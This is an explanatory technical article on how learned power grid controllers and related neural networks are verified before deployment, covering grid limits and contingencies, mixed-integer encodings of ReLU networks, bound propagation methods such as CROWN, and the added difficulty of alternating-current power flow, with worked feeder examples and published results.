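# Verifying and stress testing learned power grid controllers before deployment

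## Learned grid controllers and what must be shown about them

A learned grid controller is a program, usually a neural network, that reads measurements from an electric power grid and chooses control actions, such as a voltage setting, a generator's output, an amount of load to disconnect or a switch to open. Engineers train the controller instead of writing its rule by hand, most often using reinforcement learning. The program acts repeatedly on a simulated grid and receives a numerical reward for good outcomes, while a training algorithm adjusts its parameters to raise that reward. The resulting rule for choosing actions from measurements is called the policy. The policy and the grid respond to each other over time, forming a closed loop. Engineers use verification and stress testing to establish, before a policy acts on a real network, whether the closed loop stays within the grid's limits,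 including under conditions that did not occur in training.

Interest in such policies comes from the changing job of transmission system operators, the companies that run high-voltage networks. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) cites projections for the Netherlands in which energy consumption grows by 30 percent between 2024 and 2033 while the share of controllable sources falls by about 40 percent. Operators will have to intervene more often, with fewer power stations they can turn up or down. Learned policies still seldom act on real equipment. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found real-world use mainly in low-risk settings such as building energy management; work on the grid itself relies on simulation.

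### The grid and its limits

Power stations, wind farms and solar plants feed a transmission network, which carries power over long distances at 100,000 to 765,000 volts. Transformers then lower the voltage for the distribution network, where lines called feeders run from substations to supply homes and businesses. The *Reliability Primer* (2024), by staff of the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), explains that customers use electricity the instant generators produce it, unless it is stored.

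Current divides among all available paths according to their electrical properties, so nobody can send power from a chosen generator to a chosen customer. A power flow calculation uses the generation and load at every bus (a connection point in the network) to find the voltage at each bus and the flow on each line. In an alternating-current grid, the equations are nonlinear and involve both active power, which does useful work, and reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment and the network and strongly affects voltage. When a line disconnects, its flow shifts to the remaining lines and may overload them. If those lines also disconnect, the failure cascades.

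The thermal limit of a line is the most power it can carry without overheating. Above that limit, the conductor sags towards the ground or equipment is damaged. Voltage must stay within a band around its nominal value. Engineers express it per unit (pu), as a fraction of nominal, so a band of plus or minus 0.05 pu runs from 0.95 to 1.05. Frequency, 50 or 60 hertz depending on the region, must stay near nominal across the whole connected system. It falls when load exceeds generation and rises when generation exceeds load. The heavy turbines of conventional plants slow these changes because the kinetic energy of their spinning mass, known as inertia, briefly covers the difference. Solar plants, batteries and most modern wind farms connect through inverters, power-electronic devices that do not supply this inertia by themselves.

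A grid within all these limits may still exceed them after a single fault. A contingency is the sudden loss of one or more elements, such as a line, transformer or generator. The N-1 condition requires the grid to stay within limits after losing any one element, and N-k extends this to any k elements. Under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), operators simulate each contingency on a list. The system is in the normal state only if it stays within its limits both now and after any listed contingency, allowing for available remedial actions. It is in the alert state if it is within limits now but those actions would not be enough after some listed contingency, and in the emergency state if a limit is already breached. A policy could therefore keep every line just under its thermal limit all day and still leave the grid in the alert state throughout. North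 American planners use a comparable list of planning events, set out in the standards of the reliability body NERC.

Grid controls act on timescales from milliseconds to hours. Protective relays and inverter controls act within milliseconds to tenths of a second. Over seconds, generators swing against one another and automatic reserves arrest a fall in frequency. Slower reserves then bring frequency back to nominal over minutes. Operators change generator schedules and network switching over minutes to hours; a gas turbine can start within minutes, but a steam plant may need several hours. A controller's timescale determines what model of the grid a verifier needs. A sequence of power flow calculations, each describing a settled state, may be enough for a controller that makes a decision every five minutes. A policy that acts in the first seconds after a fault requires differential equations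 describing the machines and inverters, which are much harder to reason about.

### Policies, and networks that are not policies

In *Power Grid Topology Control*, Han, Xu and Hill (2026) sort grid control by the resource it uses: generation, load or the network itself. Researchers have trained policies for each. A voltage policy sets the reactive power of inverters, or adjusts other equipment, from voltage readings. A frequency policy changes active power when frequency departs from nominal. Emergency load shedding disconnects customers after a severe fault so that voltage or frequency recovers. It acts rarely, and shedding too little may let the grid collapse, while shedding too much blacks out customers unnecessarily.

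A topology policy changes which lines are in service, or splits a substation by moving its connections between two busbars, the common conductors inside it. This reroutes power at almost no operating cost, but the number of choices makes it difficult. *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a substation with N connected elements allows up to 2^N arrangements. Most such policies switch between settled states, but Han and colleagues also cover switching during a disturbance, such as deliberately splitting a failing grid into separate islands.

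Much of the research on topology policies uses Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from the French transmission operator RTE, which launched the Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competitions in 2019. At each five-minute step the policy observes the grid and may, by default, reconfigure one substation and switch one line. A power flow solver then computes the next state. According to Grid2Op's *Parameters* page, a line disconnects after two steps above its thermal limit, or at once above a higher threshold, and then stays out for ten steps. The run ends if a load or generator loses its connection. The competitions ran until 2023, moving from the IEEE 14-bus system, a small standard test grid, to a grid with 36 substations and then to the 118-bus system. The organisers also added batteries, more renewables, alarms to a human operator, and an automated opponent that attacks lines. In 2022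 the second- and third-place entries used search and optimisation without a learned policy. Van der Sar and colleagues point out that the simulator handles voltage and the balance between generation and load, and that its basic rules correspond to N-0, with no contingency to anticipate. A high score therefore reflects how well a policy manages line overloads and connectivity, not voltage or frequency control. *PowerZooJax* (2026), itself a benchmark for learned control, cites other newer benchmarks, including RL2Grid (2025) and MARL2Grid-TR (2026).

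Most verification work in power systems has dealt with neural networks that do not control anything over time. Some are OPF proxies, which imitate the solution of optimal power flow, the problem of finding the cheapest dispatch within grid limits. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) describes certified bounds on a proxy's worst-case violation, the largest amount by which a limit is exceeded anywhere in the operating region. Others are classifiers that judge whether an operating point is secure. They speed up dynamic security assessment, the repeated check that the grid would remain stable after each credible contingency. In *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) presented what they believed to be the first verification framework for neural networks in power systems, and applied it to such classifiers on 9-, 14- and 162-bus systems. A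 proof about a proxy or classifier covers a single pass from input to output. A control policy's output changes the grid and therefore the policy's next input, so an error that is harmless once can build up over repeated steps. Work on proxies and classifiers provides methods for verifying policies, but its results do not guarantee how any closed loop will behave.

Many networks of all these sorts use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). A ReLU network with K hidden layers takes an input x and computes

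z₀ = x

zₖ = ReLU(Wₖ zₖ₋₁ + bₖ), for k = 1, …, K

y = W₍K+1₎ z₍K₎ + b₍K+1₎

where training has fixed the weight matrices W and bias vectors b, and ReLU acts on each entry separately. Every unit, or neuron, is either off, with output zero, or on, in which case its input passes through unchanged. For a fixed pattern of on and off the whole network reduces to a linear function plus a constant. A verifier can exploit that, but n neurons have up to 2ⁿ patterns.

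### The property

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, give a general definition of safety for a neural network in feedback with a physical system. With contingencies added, it fits a grid as follows. Let x(t) be the grid's state at step t, π the policy, w(t) a disturbance such as a change in load or wind, and c a contingency. The closed loop evolves as

x(t+1) = f_c(x(t), π(x(t)), w(t)),

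where f_c is the model of the grid after contingency c. The property is that for every initial state in a declared set, every contingency on a declared list and every sequence of disturbances within declared bounds, x(t) lies in the set of acceptable states S(t) at every step up to a horizon T.

Akinwande and colleagues let the set of unsafe states change from step to step. This is necessary for grids because voltage drops during a short circuit whatever the policy does. S(t) can be chosen to allow a brief dip and then require recovery. They also require every trajectory to reach a goal set within the horizon, which for a grid could mean returning to the normal state.

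Training usually aims at something weaker. Su and colleagues distinguish constraints that must hold at every instant from cumulative ones, which bound a sum or average over time. In their example, a voltage controller is trained with a penalty that adds up, over all buses, the amount by which the voltage's deviation from nominal exceeds 0.05 pu. Such a penalty discourages violations but doesn't rule them out, and the average can be good despite a short, dangerous excursion. They note that a designer can easily keep a policy's actions within their allowed range by restricting the choices, but keeping the next state within limits is hard because the grid's response is nonlinear.

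### Proof, search and sampling

A proof covers the whole operating region at once. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) combine policy and dynamics into one function and check whether an inequality holds for every state in a box. Their tool returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". A "verified" result is a certificate, a proof that the property holds everywhere in the region for the model used. It does not cover states outside the region, or a grid that behaves differently from the model.

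A verification method is sound if it never declares an unsafe case safe, relative to its model. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns either a proof or a counterexample, a specific condition in which the property fails. A sound but incomplete method may answer "unknown" for a safe policy. Some methods also raise false alarms, reporting a violation where the property holds. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) counts these against completeness, whereas *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) counts them against soundness. The narrower meaning of soundness, which rules out only a false "safe", covers the error a grid operator should fear. Even when a method is sound on paper, bugs in its software can make it certify a property for which a counterexample exists, as *SoundnessBench* (2024) notes.

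*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Corso, Moss and colleagues, reviews methods that search directly for counterexamples. They treat the controller and its surroundings as a black box in simulation and look for disturbances that cause a failure, or for the most likely failure. These methods need no access to the network's weights and can work with simulators too detailed for any prover to handle. A single reproducible failure refutes the property for that simulator. An unsuccessful search does not prove that the property holds, though a long search by a strong method is better evidence for it than a short one.

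Testing on samples estimates how often a policy fails. If a thousand independently drawn scenarios produce no failure, the failure rate is below about 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence, provided that real grid conditions follow the same distribution. This result does not bound the worst case. Stiasny, Chevalier and colleagues (2022) stress in *Closing the Loop* that test statistics give no indication of behaviour at unseen points. Their example is a neural network that predicts N-1 stability margins for a planned North Sea wind hub. Testing every point is also impractical, since ten input quantities at ten values each already make ten billion cases.

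Survival scores in Grid2Op are statistical evidence of this kind. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) trained a policy for the 14-bus grid that survived an average of 98.43 percent of 8,064 steps, or 28 simulated days. That average could come from many runs ending slightly early or from a few ending in the first days. The standard deviation across scenarios, 515 steps, suggests an uneven spread. A prover or a search method would focus on the runs that fail.

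### A feeder as a running example

A single feeder with one controllable inverter is small enough to work through by hand. Let e(t) be the deviation of its voltage from nominal at step t, in per unit, and q(t) the reactive power that the inverter injects, with

e(t) = d + X q(t), q(0) = 0, X = 0.1.

The constant X gives the voltage change per unit of reactive power. The term d stands for the effect of everything else, such as household load and rooftop solar. It is unknown but constant, and lies between −0.06 and 0.06 pu. This is a linear simplification of the power flow equations. The controller measures e(t) and sets the next injection to

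q(t+1) = −k [ReLU(e(t) − 0.02) − ReLU(−e(t) − 0.02)].

For deviations within 0.02 pu, both terms are zero and the inverter does nothing. The inverter absorbs reactive power to lower the voltage when the deviation is above that band, and injects reactive power to raise the voltage when the deviation is below it. The amount of reactive power is proportional to the excess and to the gain k, a positive number the designer chooses. The rule is a ReLU network with one input, one hidden layer of two neurons and one output.

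Once the inverter has first acted, the voltage deviation must stay within 0.05 pu, that is, |e(t)| ≤ 0.05 for every d in the interval and every t ≥ 1. Step 0 is exempt because the inverter has not yet acted, and d alone can move the voltage 0.06 pu from nominal.

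## Exact verification by mixed-integer optimisation

An optimiser can check the feeder's voltage limit by finding the largest deviation that any d between −0.06 and 0.06 produces. If that maximum is below 0.05 pu, the limit holds. If it is above, the d that produces it is a counterexample. An ordinary linear optimisation problem cannot represent the ReLU function's kink at zero. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) can, because it restricts some variables to the values 0 and 1.

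### Encoding a neuron

Let a be the input to a neuron and z = max(a, 0) its output, and suppose that a is known to lie between a negative lower bound l and a positive upper bound u. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, prove that the neuron is equivalent to four linear inequalities and one binary variable b:

z ≥ 0

z ≥ a

z ≤ u b

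z ≤ a − l(1 − b)

b ∈ {0, 1}

With b = 0, the first and third inequalities force z to zero, and the second then allows only inputs with a ≤ 0. The fourth becomes z ≤ a − l, which always holds because a is never below l. With b = 1, the second and fourth force z to equal a, the first requires a ≥ 0, and the third has no effect. Engineers call this a big-M encoding because M is the usual symbol for a constant large enough to make an inequality redundant. Here those constants are u and −l.

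A neuron whose lower bound is zero or more is always on, so z = a. If its upper bound is zero or less, it is always off and z = 0. Neither kind needs a binary variable, so the problem has one only for each remaining neuron. The verifier adds the linear equations that connect the layers, describes the operating region by linear inequalities, and maximises the amount by which some quantity exceeds its limit. That quantity must be linear or piecewise linear in the variables. The maximum is the exact worst-case violation for the model used.

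### One step of the feeder

Take k = 4 and let d range from 0 to 0.06. The inverter starts with q(0) = 0, so the controller first measures e(0) = d. Its second neuron receives −d − 0.02, which lies between −0.08 and −0.02, and therefore stays off. The first receives d − 0.02, which lies between −0.02 and 0.04, and is undecided. Writing z for its output gives q(1) = −4z and

e(1) = d + 0.1 × (−4z) = d − 0.4z.

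The verification problem has two continuous variables and one binary:

maximise d − 0.4z

subject to 0 ≤ d ≤ 0.06, z ≥ 0, z ≥ d − 0.02, z ≤ 0.04b, z ≤ d − 0.02 + 0.02(1 − b), b ∈ {0, 1}.

On the inactive branch, b = 0, the constraints give z = 0 and d ≤ 0.02, so e(1) is at most 0.02 pu. On the active branch, z = d − 0.02 and e(1) = 0.6d + 0.008, which rises with d and reaches 0.044 pu at d = 0.06. Since e(1) is not negative on either branch, |e(1)| never exceeds 0.044 pu. The controller treats high and low voltages symmetrically, so the same bound holds for negative d. This proves that the deviation stays within the 0.05 pu limit at the first step, with a margin of 0.006 pu.

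A weaker controller with k = 2 fails the same check because its maximum is 0.052 pu. The solver would return d = 0.06 as the counterexample. Neither result covers t = 2 or later.

### What the exact answer costs

Two branches are easy to work through by hand, but for larger networks, solvers use branch and bound to avoid listing every on-off pattern. The solver first lets each binary variable take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves a linear program whose maximum can't be lower than the true one. If this upper bound is too high to be useful, the solver fixes one binary at 0 and then at 1, and bounds the two smaller problems separately. It discards any branch whose upper bound is below a violation it has found. When the highest remaining bound equals the worst violation found, that violation is the exact maximum. An engineer who stops the solver early still has a valid upper bound and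 the worst input found so far. On the feeder, the first linear program gives 0.044 with b = 1, so no branching is necessary.

The total number of neurons is a poor predictor of running time. Tjeng and colleagues tested image classifiers and found that a network with 48,064 neurons, about 312 of them undecided per image, took 46 seconds on average to verify. Another network with only 500 neurons, 298 of them undecided, took 312 seconds.

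Close bounds l and u decide more neurons in advance and tighten the linear program for the rest. Tjeng and colleagues first used interval arithmetic, which carries the lowest and highest possible values through the layers, then solved linear programs for better bounds only where these could still make a difference. In one test, replacing the separate bounds with a single symmetric constant raised the average time from 3.5 seconds to about 4,600 seconds. These tests concerned small changes to individual images, whereas a grid operator wants a result for a wide range of loads and generation, which leaves more neurons undecided.

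### A constant answer and a correct one

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis applied the encoding to their security classifiers. Their 9-bus system had three generators, a wind farm and an uncertain load. A point counted as safe if lines and generators stayed within limits in the intact grid and after each of six single-line outages. They calculated the flows with the DC approximation, a linear model that holds voltage magnitudes constant and ignores reactive power and losses. The classifier had three hidden layers of 50 neurons and labelled 98.3 percent of test points correctly.

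For a chosen operating point, the MILP finds the smallest input change that flips the classifier's answer, so the answer is provably constant within that distance. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis describe this region as free of adversarial examples, which are small input changes that lead the classifier to a wrong answer. That description is correct only if the grid's true status is also constant in the region. The MILP does not check this, because it encodes the classifier's equations and contains no model of the grid.

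In their results, one version of the 9-bus classifier provably classified as "safe" all changes of up to 32.7 percent of each input's range, starting from the point of minimum generation and load. Dense sampling of the grid model put the true boundary at 31.7 percent. The outer edge of the certified region therefore contained unsafe points classified as safe, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

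Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis recalculated the security of each input at which the classifier's answer flipped, to find the real errors. Many flips were correct because the operating point had crossed the true security boundary, and the rest were adversarial examples. The researchers added 1,152 of these, collected from the 8,500 training points, to the training data and retrained the classifier. Test accuracy rose from 97.8 to 99.5 percent, and the share of test points with an adversarial example within 10 percent of the input range fell from 2.9 to 0.9 percent. However, any certificate for the old network does not apply to the retrained one.

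The 14-bus classifier assessed operating points for both N-1 security and whether the grid would settle after a small disturbance. Its 99.8 percent accuracy on the test set showed little about its quality, because labelling every point "unsafe" would have scored 99.0 percent. The MILP found a safe operating point from which a 0.5 percent change caused the classifier to output a false "unsafe". Such errors cost money but do not endanger supply.

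For the DC version of the 162-bus system, the solver returned no answer within 50 minutes on a classifier with four layers of 100 neurons. After retraining with 80 percent of the weights set to zero, the same query took 22 seconds, with no loss of test accuracy. A second version used the full alternating-current (AC) equations with uncertain loads and wind. Its classifier was correct on 90.5 percent of test points and misclassified 609 of 13,944 unsafe points as safe. A further 4.2 percent of test points had an adversarial example within 0.1 percent of the input range.

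### Worst cases in DC optimal power flow

An OPF proxy is correct if its output respects the grid's limits. Under the DC approximation, line flows depend linearly on generation and load, so the MILP can include the flow equations alongside the neural network. A solver can then find the largest possible overload on a line. Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, did this for seven test systems of 9 to 300 buses. Each load could vary independently between 60 and 100 percent of its maximum, with the topology fixed. They trained five proxies per system, each with three hidden layers of 50 neurons, and compared the exact worst case with the worst violation among the 100,000 samples used for training and testing. The table gives the averages for the five larger systems, in megawatts.

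| System | Generator limit, worst sample | Generator limit, exact | Line limit, worst sample | Line limit, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39-bus | 51.9 | 270.6 | 37.2 | 120.0 |
| 57-bus | 4.2 | 23.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 118-bus | 149.4 | 997.8 | 15.6 | 510.8 |
| 162-bus | 228.0 | 1,563.3 | 180.0 | 974.1 |
| 300-bus | 474.5 | 3,658.5 | 692.7 | 3,449.3 |

Most exact values were between one and eight times the sampled ones, but the line violation on the 118-bus system was nearly 33 times the sampled value. That system's maximum load is 4,242 MW, so a generator violation of almost 1,000 MW would make the dispatch useless. On the 57-bus system, the exact line violation of zero proves that no load pattern in the region overloads a line. Computation took about five minutes per network on a laptop, mostly to tighten the bounds.

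The worst cases lay at the edge of the operating region. Random sampling seldom reaches the edge when there are dozens of loads, because many of them would have to be near their limits at once. Venzke and colleagues narrowed each load's range to 68–92 percent of its maximum on three systems, which cut every worst case to less than a fifth of its original size. They recommend training a proxy on a wider region than it will operate in.

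Real loads rise and fall together, so a corner of the region where neighbouring loads sit at opposite extremes may never occur. The MILP can use any region described by linear inequalities, so an engineer could exclude implausible combinations before solving. The certificate would then also depend on the engineer's judgement of which combinations are implausible.

Venzke and colleagues reduced the number of binary variables by fixing any neuron that was always on, or always off, throughout their samples, which weakens the claim that these values are exact. They fixed more than half of the neurons this way. Tjeng and colleagues fix a neuron only when its bounds prove that it can't switch. A neuron that never switched in 100,000 samples might still switch in an unsampled corner, where the worst cases tend to be. The published figures are exact for the problem given to the solver, but a strict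 certificate for the original network would need proven bounds for every fixed neuron.

Venzke and colleagues also measured how far the proxy's dispatch could be from the true optimum. They added the optimality conditions of the DC problem to the MILP, so that one optimisation contained both the proxy's dispatch and the optimal one. On the 118-bus system, the largest error in a generator's setting was 266 percent of its operating range, whereas the largest error in the samples was 35 percent. The added conditions require more binary variables, and the solver could not finish the 162- and 300-bus cases within three hours.

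The limit check is the more useful of the two for a control policy. A MILP that contains both the policy and a linear grid model can test directly whether voltages and flows stay within their limits. The result holds for one decision and one topology. Verifying N-1 security this way would require adding the flow equations for each outage or solving a separate problem for each.

### Why alternating-current power flow is harder

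The DC approximation leaves out voltage magnitudes, so it can't be used to verify a voltage controller. In the AC equations, power depends on products of voltages. If a vector v holds the real and imaginary parts of every bus voltage, the power injected at bus i is vᵀMᵢv, where the matrix Mᵢ depends on the lines. Most of these expressions are nonconvex, so a solver can reach a point where every small move reduces the violation even though a worse violation exists elsewhere. Fixing all the binary variables leaves an easy linear program in the DC case, but the problem that remains in the AC case is still hard, and the solver has to split the voltage ranges as well as the neuron states.

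In *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021) could not establish a proxy's worst line overload on the 39-bus system because the solver had not closed the gap between its bounds after five hours.

*Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis, 2022) studies networks that imitate the power flow equations, taking bus voltages as input and predicting power injections and line currents. Its method, Sequential Targeted Tightening, computes a guaranteed upper bound on the largest difference between the network's predictions and the true equations, without finding the exact maximum.

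The method first replaces every product of two variables, such as vᵢvⱼ, with a new variable Vᵢⱼ, which makes the expression to maximise linear. Requiring each Vᵢⱼ to equal its product would make the problem hard again, so the method requires only that the matrix of new variables, bordered by the original ones, have no negative eigenvalues. It treats products of the binary variables in the same way. The result is a semidefinite program, a convex problem in which any local maximum is also global. This program allows every solution of the original problem and many that the original rules out, so its maximum is a valid upper bound but usually a very loose one.

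Extra inequalities called Sherali-Adams cuts then remove false solutions. If two linear expressions are both non-negative, so is their product. Suppose a voltage v lies between 0.95 and 1.05. Then (v − 0.95)(1.05 − v) ≥ 0, and writing V for v² turns this into

V ≤ 2v − 0.9975.

At v = 1, the cut limits V to 1.0025, close to the true value of 1. Without the cut, V would have no upper limit, since the eigenvalue condition only requires V to be at least v².

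N linear inequalities produce N² such products, each a possible cut. Even the 14-bus example had 398 inequalities and 158,404 possible cuts, too many to include together. The method solves the problem with a few cuts, finds which of the others the solution violates most, adds those, and solves again. In the 14-bus example, adding eight cuts in each of four rounds also removed the violations of about 2,500 other cuts. Each round lowers the bound or leaves it unchanged, and the bound is valid after every round, so an engineer can stop after any of them.

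Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis compared the method with Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, on systems of 14, 57, 118 and 200 buses, giving both the same time. For active power at the most connected buses, Gurobi's upper bound was on average 10 times as high as the method's on the 14-bus system, about twice as high on the 118-bus system and 949 times as high on the 200-bus system. These ratios do not measure how close either bound is to the true worst case. Gurobi did better in some comparisons. On one 57-bus voltage query, where the quadratic part happened to be convex, it found the exact answer almost a hundred times faster.

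The neural networks in these tests were small, with one hidden layer of 25 to 100 neurons, and the 200-bus runs took about 40 minutes for each quantity. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis report that the semidefinite solver had numerical problems and that much larger matrices would be prohibitive. They outline how the method could check an OPF proxy against line limits but did not test this use. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* concludes that exact mixed-integer methods are typically limited to moderately sized networks with linear constraints. It instead uses CROWN, which propagates bounds through the neural network, on AC systems of up to 793 buses.

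## Faster verification by propagating bounds

A verifier can prove that a limit holds without finding the exact worst case. It only needs an upper bound on the voltage deviation that is below the limit, and a rough bound takes far less computation than an exact maximum. Bound propagation methods compute such bounds layer by layer through a neural network. They mostly need matrix multiplications, which graphics processors (GPUs) perform quickly, and they split the problem into cases only when the first bound is too loose.

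### Intervals and sloping lines

The simplest method is interval bound propagation. *Fast and Certified Bounding of Security-Constrained DCOPF via Interval Bound Propagation* (Tekeler, Chevalier and colleagues, 2025) describes each input range by its midpoint m and half-width r. A layer with weights W and biases b turns the midpoints into Wm + b and the half-widths into |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. ReLU never decreases, so the verifier applies it to the two ends of each new range and moves on to the next layer.

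On the feeder with k = 4 and d between 0 and 0.06, the deviation at the first step is e(1) = d − 0.4z, where z = ReLU(d − 0.02) lies between 0 and 0.04. Interval arithmetic bounds the deviation by combining the largest d with the smallest z, which gives 0.06 pu. This bound is above the 0.05 pu limit and no better than the bound without a controller. When d is 0.06, z is actually 0.04, but intervals record only the range of each quantity, not how z depends on d.

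CROWN keeps that connection by bounding each neuron with sloping lines. If a neuron's input a lies between l < 0 and u > 0, its output z satisfies

αa ≤ z ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l), for any slope α between 0 and 1.

The verifier starts from the quantity it wants to bound and works backwards, as Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*. It replaces each neuron with one of its two lines until only the inputs remain. The sign of the neuron's coefficient determines which line keeps the bound valid. On the feeder, z has the coefficient −0.4, so an upper bound on e(1) requires a lower bound on z. A ReLU's output is never less than its input, which is the lower line with α = 1. Hence z ≥ d − 0.02 and

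e(1) ≤ d − 0.4(d − 0.02) = 0.6d + 0.008 ≤ 0.044 pu.

This matches the exact maximum from the mixed-integer program, without a binary variable or a solver.

In a deeper network, the verifier also needs the bounds l and u for every hidden neuron. It computes them by treating each hidden layer in turn as the output. Once a bound is written in terms of the inputs alone, it is a linear function of the loads, and the sign of each coefficient determines which end of that load's range is worst.

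### Adjusting slopes and splitting cases

CROWN sets the lower slope to 1 if the neuron's input range extends further above zero than below it, and to 0 otherwise. This rule gave the right slope for positive d. Over the feeder's whole interval, from −0.06 to 0.06, the same neuron's input runs from −0.08 to 0.04, so the rule picks 0 and the bound returns to 0.06 pu. An extension called α-CROWN optimizes the slopes by gradient descent. Here the bound is 0.06 − 0.016α, where α is the lower slope, so the method raises α to 1 and recovers 0.044 pu for the whole interval. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so stopping the optimization early only makes the bound looser.

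Adjusting slopes is often not enough in larger networks, where the small errors of many undecided neurons add up. β-CROWN then uses branch and bound on the neurons' on-off states. Take the feeder again with d from 0 to 0.06. In the "off" branch, z = 0 and e(1) = d, and the branch applies only where d ≤ 0.02. Plain bound propagation works with input ranges and has no place for an extra condition of this kind. β-CROWN therefore adds the condition to the bound with a multiplier β ≥ 0:

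e(1) ≤ d + β(0.02 − d).

The added term is never negative where the condition holds, so the inequality is valid for every such β. With β = 0, the bound is 0.06 pu. Setting β = 1 cancels the two d terms and lowers the bound to 0.02 pu, the true maximum in that branch. Gradient descent finds good values of β as it does for α, and a GPU can process many branches at once. For ReLU networks, the splitting makes the method complete.

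A ReLU splits naturally at zero, where its two straight pieces meet, but the sines, squares and products in AC grid equations have no such point. Shi and colleagues' method, GenBaB, splits the input range of these functions at the point that leaves the least area between the upper and lower bounding lines on the two sides. It calculates these points in advance and stores them in a table. For example, if a voltage ranges from 0.95 to 1.05 pu, a straight line joining the ends of the curve for its square lies up to 0.0025 above the curve. Splitting the range at 1.0 reduces that error to about 0.0006. In one test on an image classifier built from sine functions, GenBaB raised the number of proved cases from 4 to 60 out of 100.

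The open-source verifier α,β-CROWN combines all of these methods.

### Adding the grid to the network

Bound propagation works on any fixed sequence of operations, so an engineer can append the grid's equations to the neural network as extra layers. The verifier then bounds line flows or voltages directly.

A grid has hundreds of limits, and checking them one at a time is slow. Chevalier, Murzakhanov and Chatzivasileiadis (2023), in *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems*, showed how to check them together. The larger of two numbers is

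max(x, y) = x + ReLU(y − x),

so a few ReLU layers can compare violations in pairs, then compare the winners, until only the largest remains. Reducing 2ⁿ violations to one takes 2ⁿ − 1 extra neurons and involves no approximation. (They write the rule for the smallest margin, which is the same with signs reversed.)

One test compared α,β-CROWN with Gurobi on a 1,000-neuron proxy for DC optimal power flow on a 300-bus system. Both checked whether the proxy could violate any of the 68 generator limits when each load varied by up to 25 percent either way. With the limits set at 80 to 110 percent of nominal, α,β-CROWN found a violation in about 6 seconds, while Gurobi took 35 to 43 seconds. At 120 percent, α,β-CROWN proved in 18 seconds that no violation exists, while Gurobi had not finished after an hour. The speed matters for large systems, but the proof holds only for limits 20 percent looser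 than nominal, and the proxy violates the nominal limits.

Under the DC approximation, the graph can also include single-line outages. Line flows are then a fixed matrix times the power injected at each bus, and removing a line changes that matrix by a simple correction. Tekeler and colleagues used this to compute the flows after all listed outages at once, on systems of up to 8,316 buses with thousands of contingencies. They bounded the best achievable market value of a dispatch, without a neural network. On small systems, their interval bounds came within 4 percent of the optimum on average. An engineer could append the same flow equations to a learned dispatch policy.

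AC equations contain products of voltages and currents. Suppose x lies between x₁ and x₂, and y between y₁ and y₂. Then (x − x₁)(y − y₁) cannot be negative, and multiplying it out gives

xy ≥ x₁y + y₁x − x₁y₁.

The other three pairs of end points give one more lower bound and two upper bounds. These four are the McCormick bounds, the tightest linear bounds that hold over the whole rectangle. The cut V ≤ 2v − 0.9975, used earlier to limit a squared voltage, is one of them with x = y = v. The largest error is a quarter of the product of the two ranges' widths, so narrow voltage and current ranges give much tighter bounds on power.

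Limits on voltage and current apply to magnitudes, √(r² + i²), where r and i are the real and imaginary parts. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* gives piecewise linear bounds for these. If M is the larger of |r| and |i|, and m the smaller, then

max(M, (M + m)/√2) ≤ √(r² + i²) ≤ M + (√2 − 1)m.

For r = 3 and i = 4, the true value is 5 and the bounds are 4.95 and 5.24. Neither bound is ever off by more than about 8 percent.

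### Why a power flow solver blocks the method

The same work compares two kinds of proxy for AC optimal power flow. A "power network" takes the demand at each bus and returns an active power and a voltage setpoint for every generator. A conventional power flow solver then calculates the rest of the grid's state. This arrangement suits operators, who control those setpoints, and a converged solution guarantees that power balances at every bus. But the solver starts from a guess of the voltages and adjusts it repeatedly until the equations balance, so there is no fixed formula through which to propagate bounds. The verifier can therefore certify the generator setpoints, but not line flows or the voltages at buses without generators.

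A "voltage network" avoids the solver by predicting the real and imaginary parts of every bus voltage. Multiplying the voltages by a matrix gives the currents, and products of voltages and currents give the powers, so the verifier can check every limit. However, the predicted voltages may not match the actual demand. A generator can make up the difference at its own bus, but nothing can do so at a bus with only a load. The certificate therefore covers only the predicted voltages. If an operator sent the matching setpoints to the generators, the real grid would settle at somewhat different voltages.

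This obstacle arises at every step if a learned controller's simulator uses an AC power flow solver to compute the effect of each action. One possible solution is to compute guaranteed bounds on the solver's answer, which *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* leaves to future work. Chevalier and colleagues instead derived a way to add linear power balance equations as constraints, each with a multiplier like β. They tested it without branching on a 4-bus system with line outages and a four-neuron proxy. It certified the two cases with the loosest line limits but could not certify the four with tighter limits, although an exact solver proved all six safe.

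### Training a network to be verifiable

In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, researchers, most of them at the Technical University of Denmark, used bound propagation during training. They generated 55,000 demand scenarios for each of four test systems, which had 57, 118, 300 and 793 buses, with every load between 60 and 100 percent of its nominal value. For each system they trained two neural networks for power and two for voltage, all with three hidden layers of 75 to 250 neurons.

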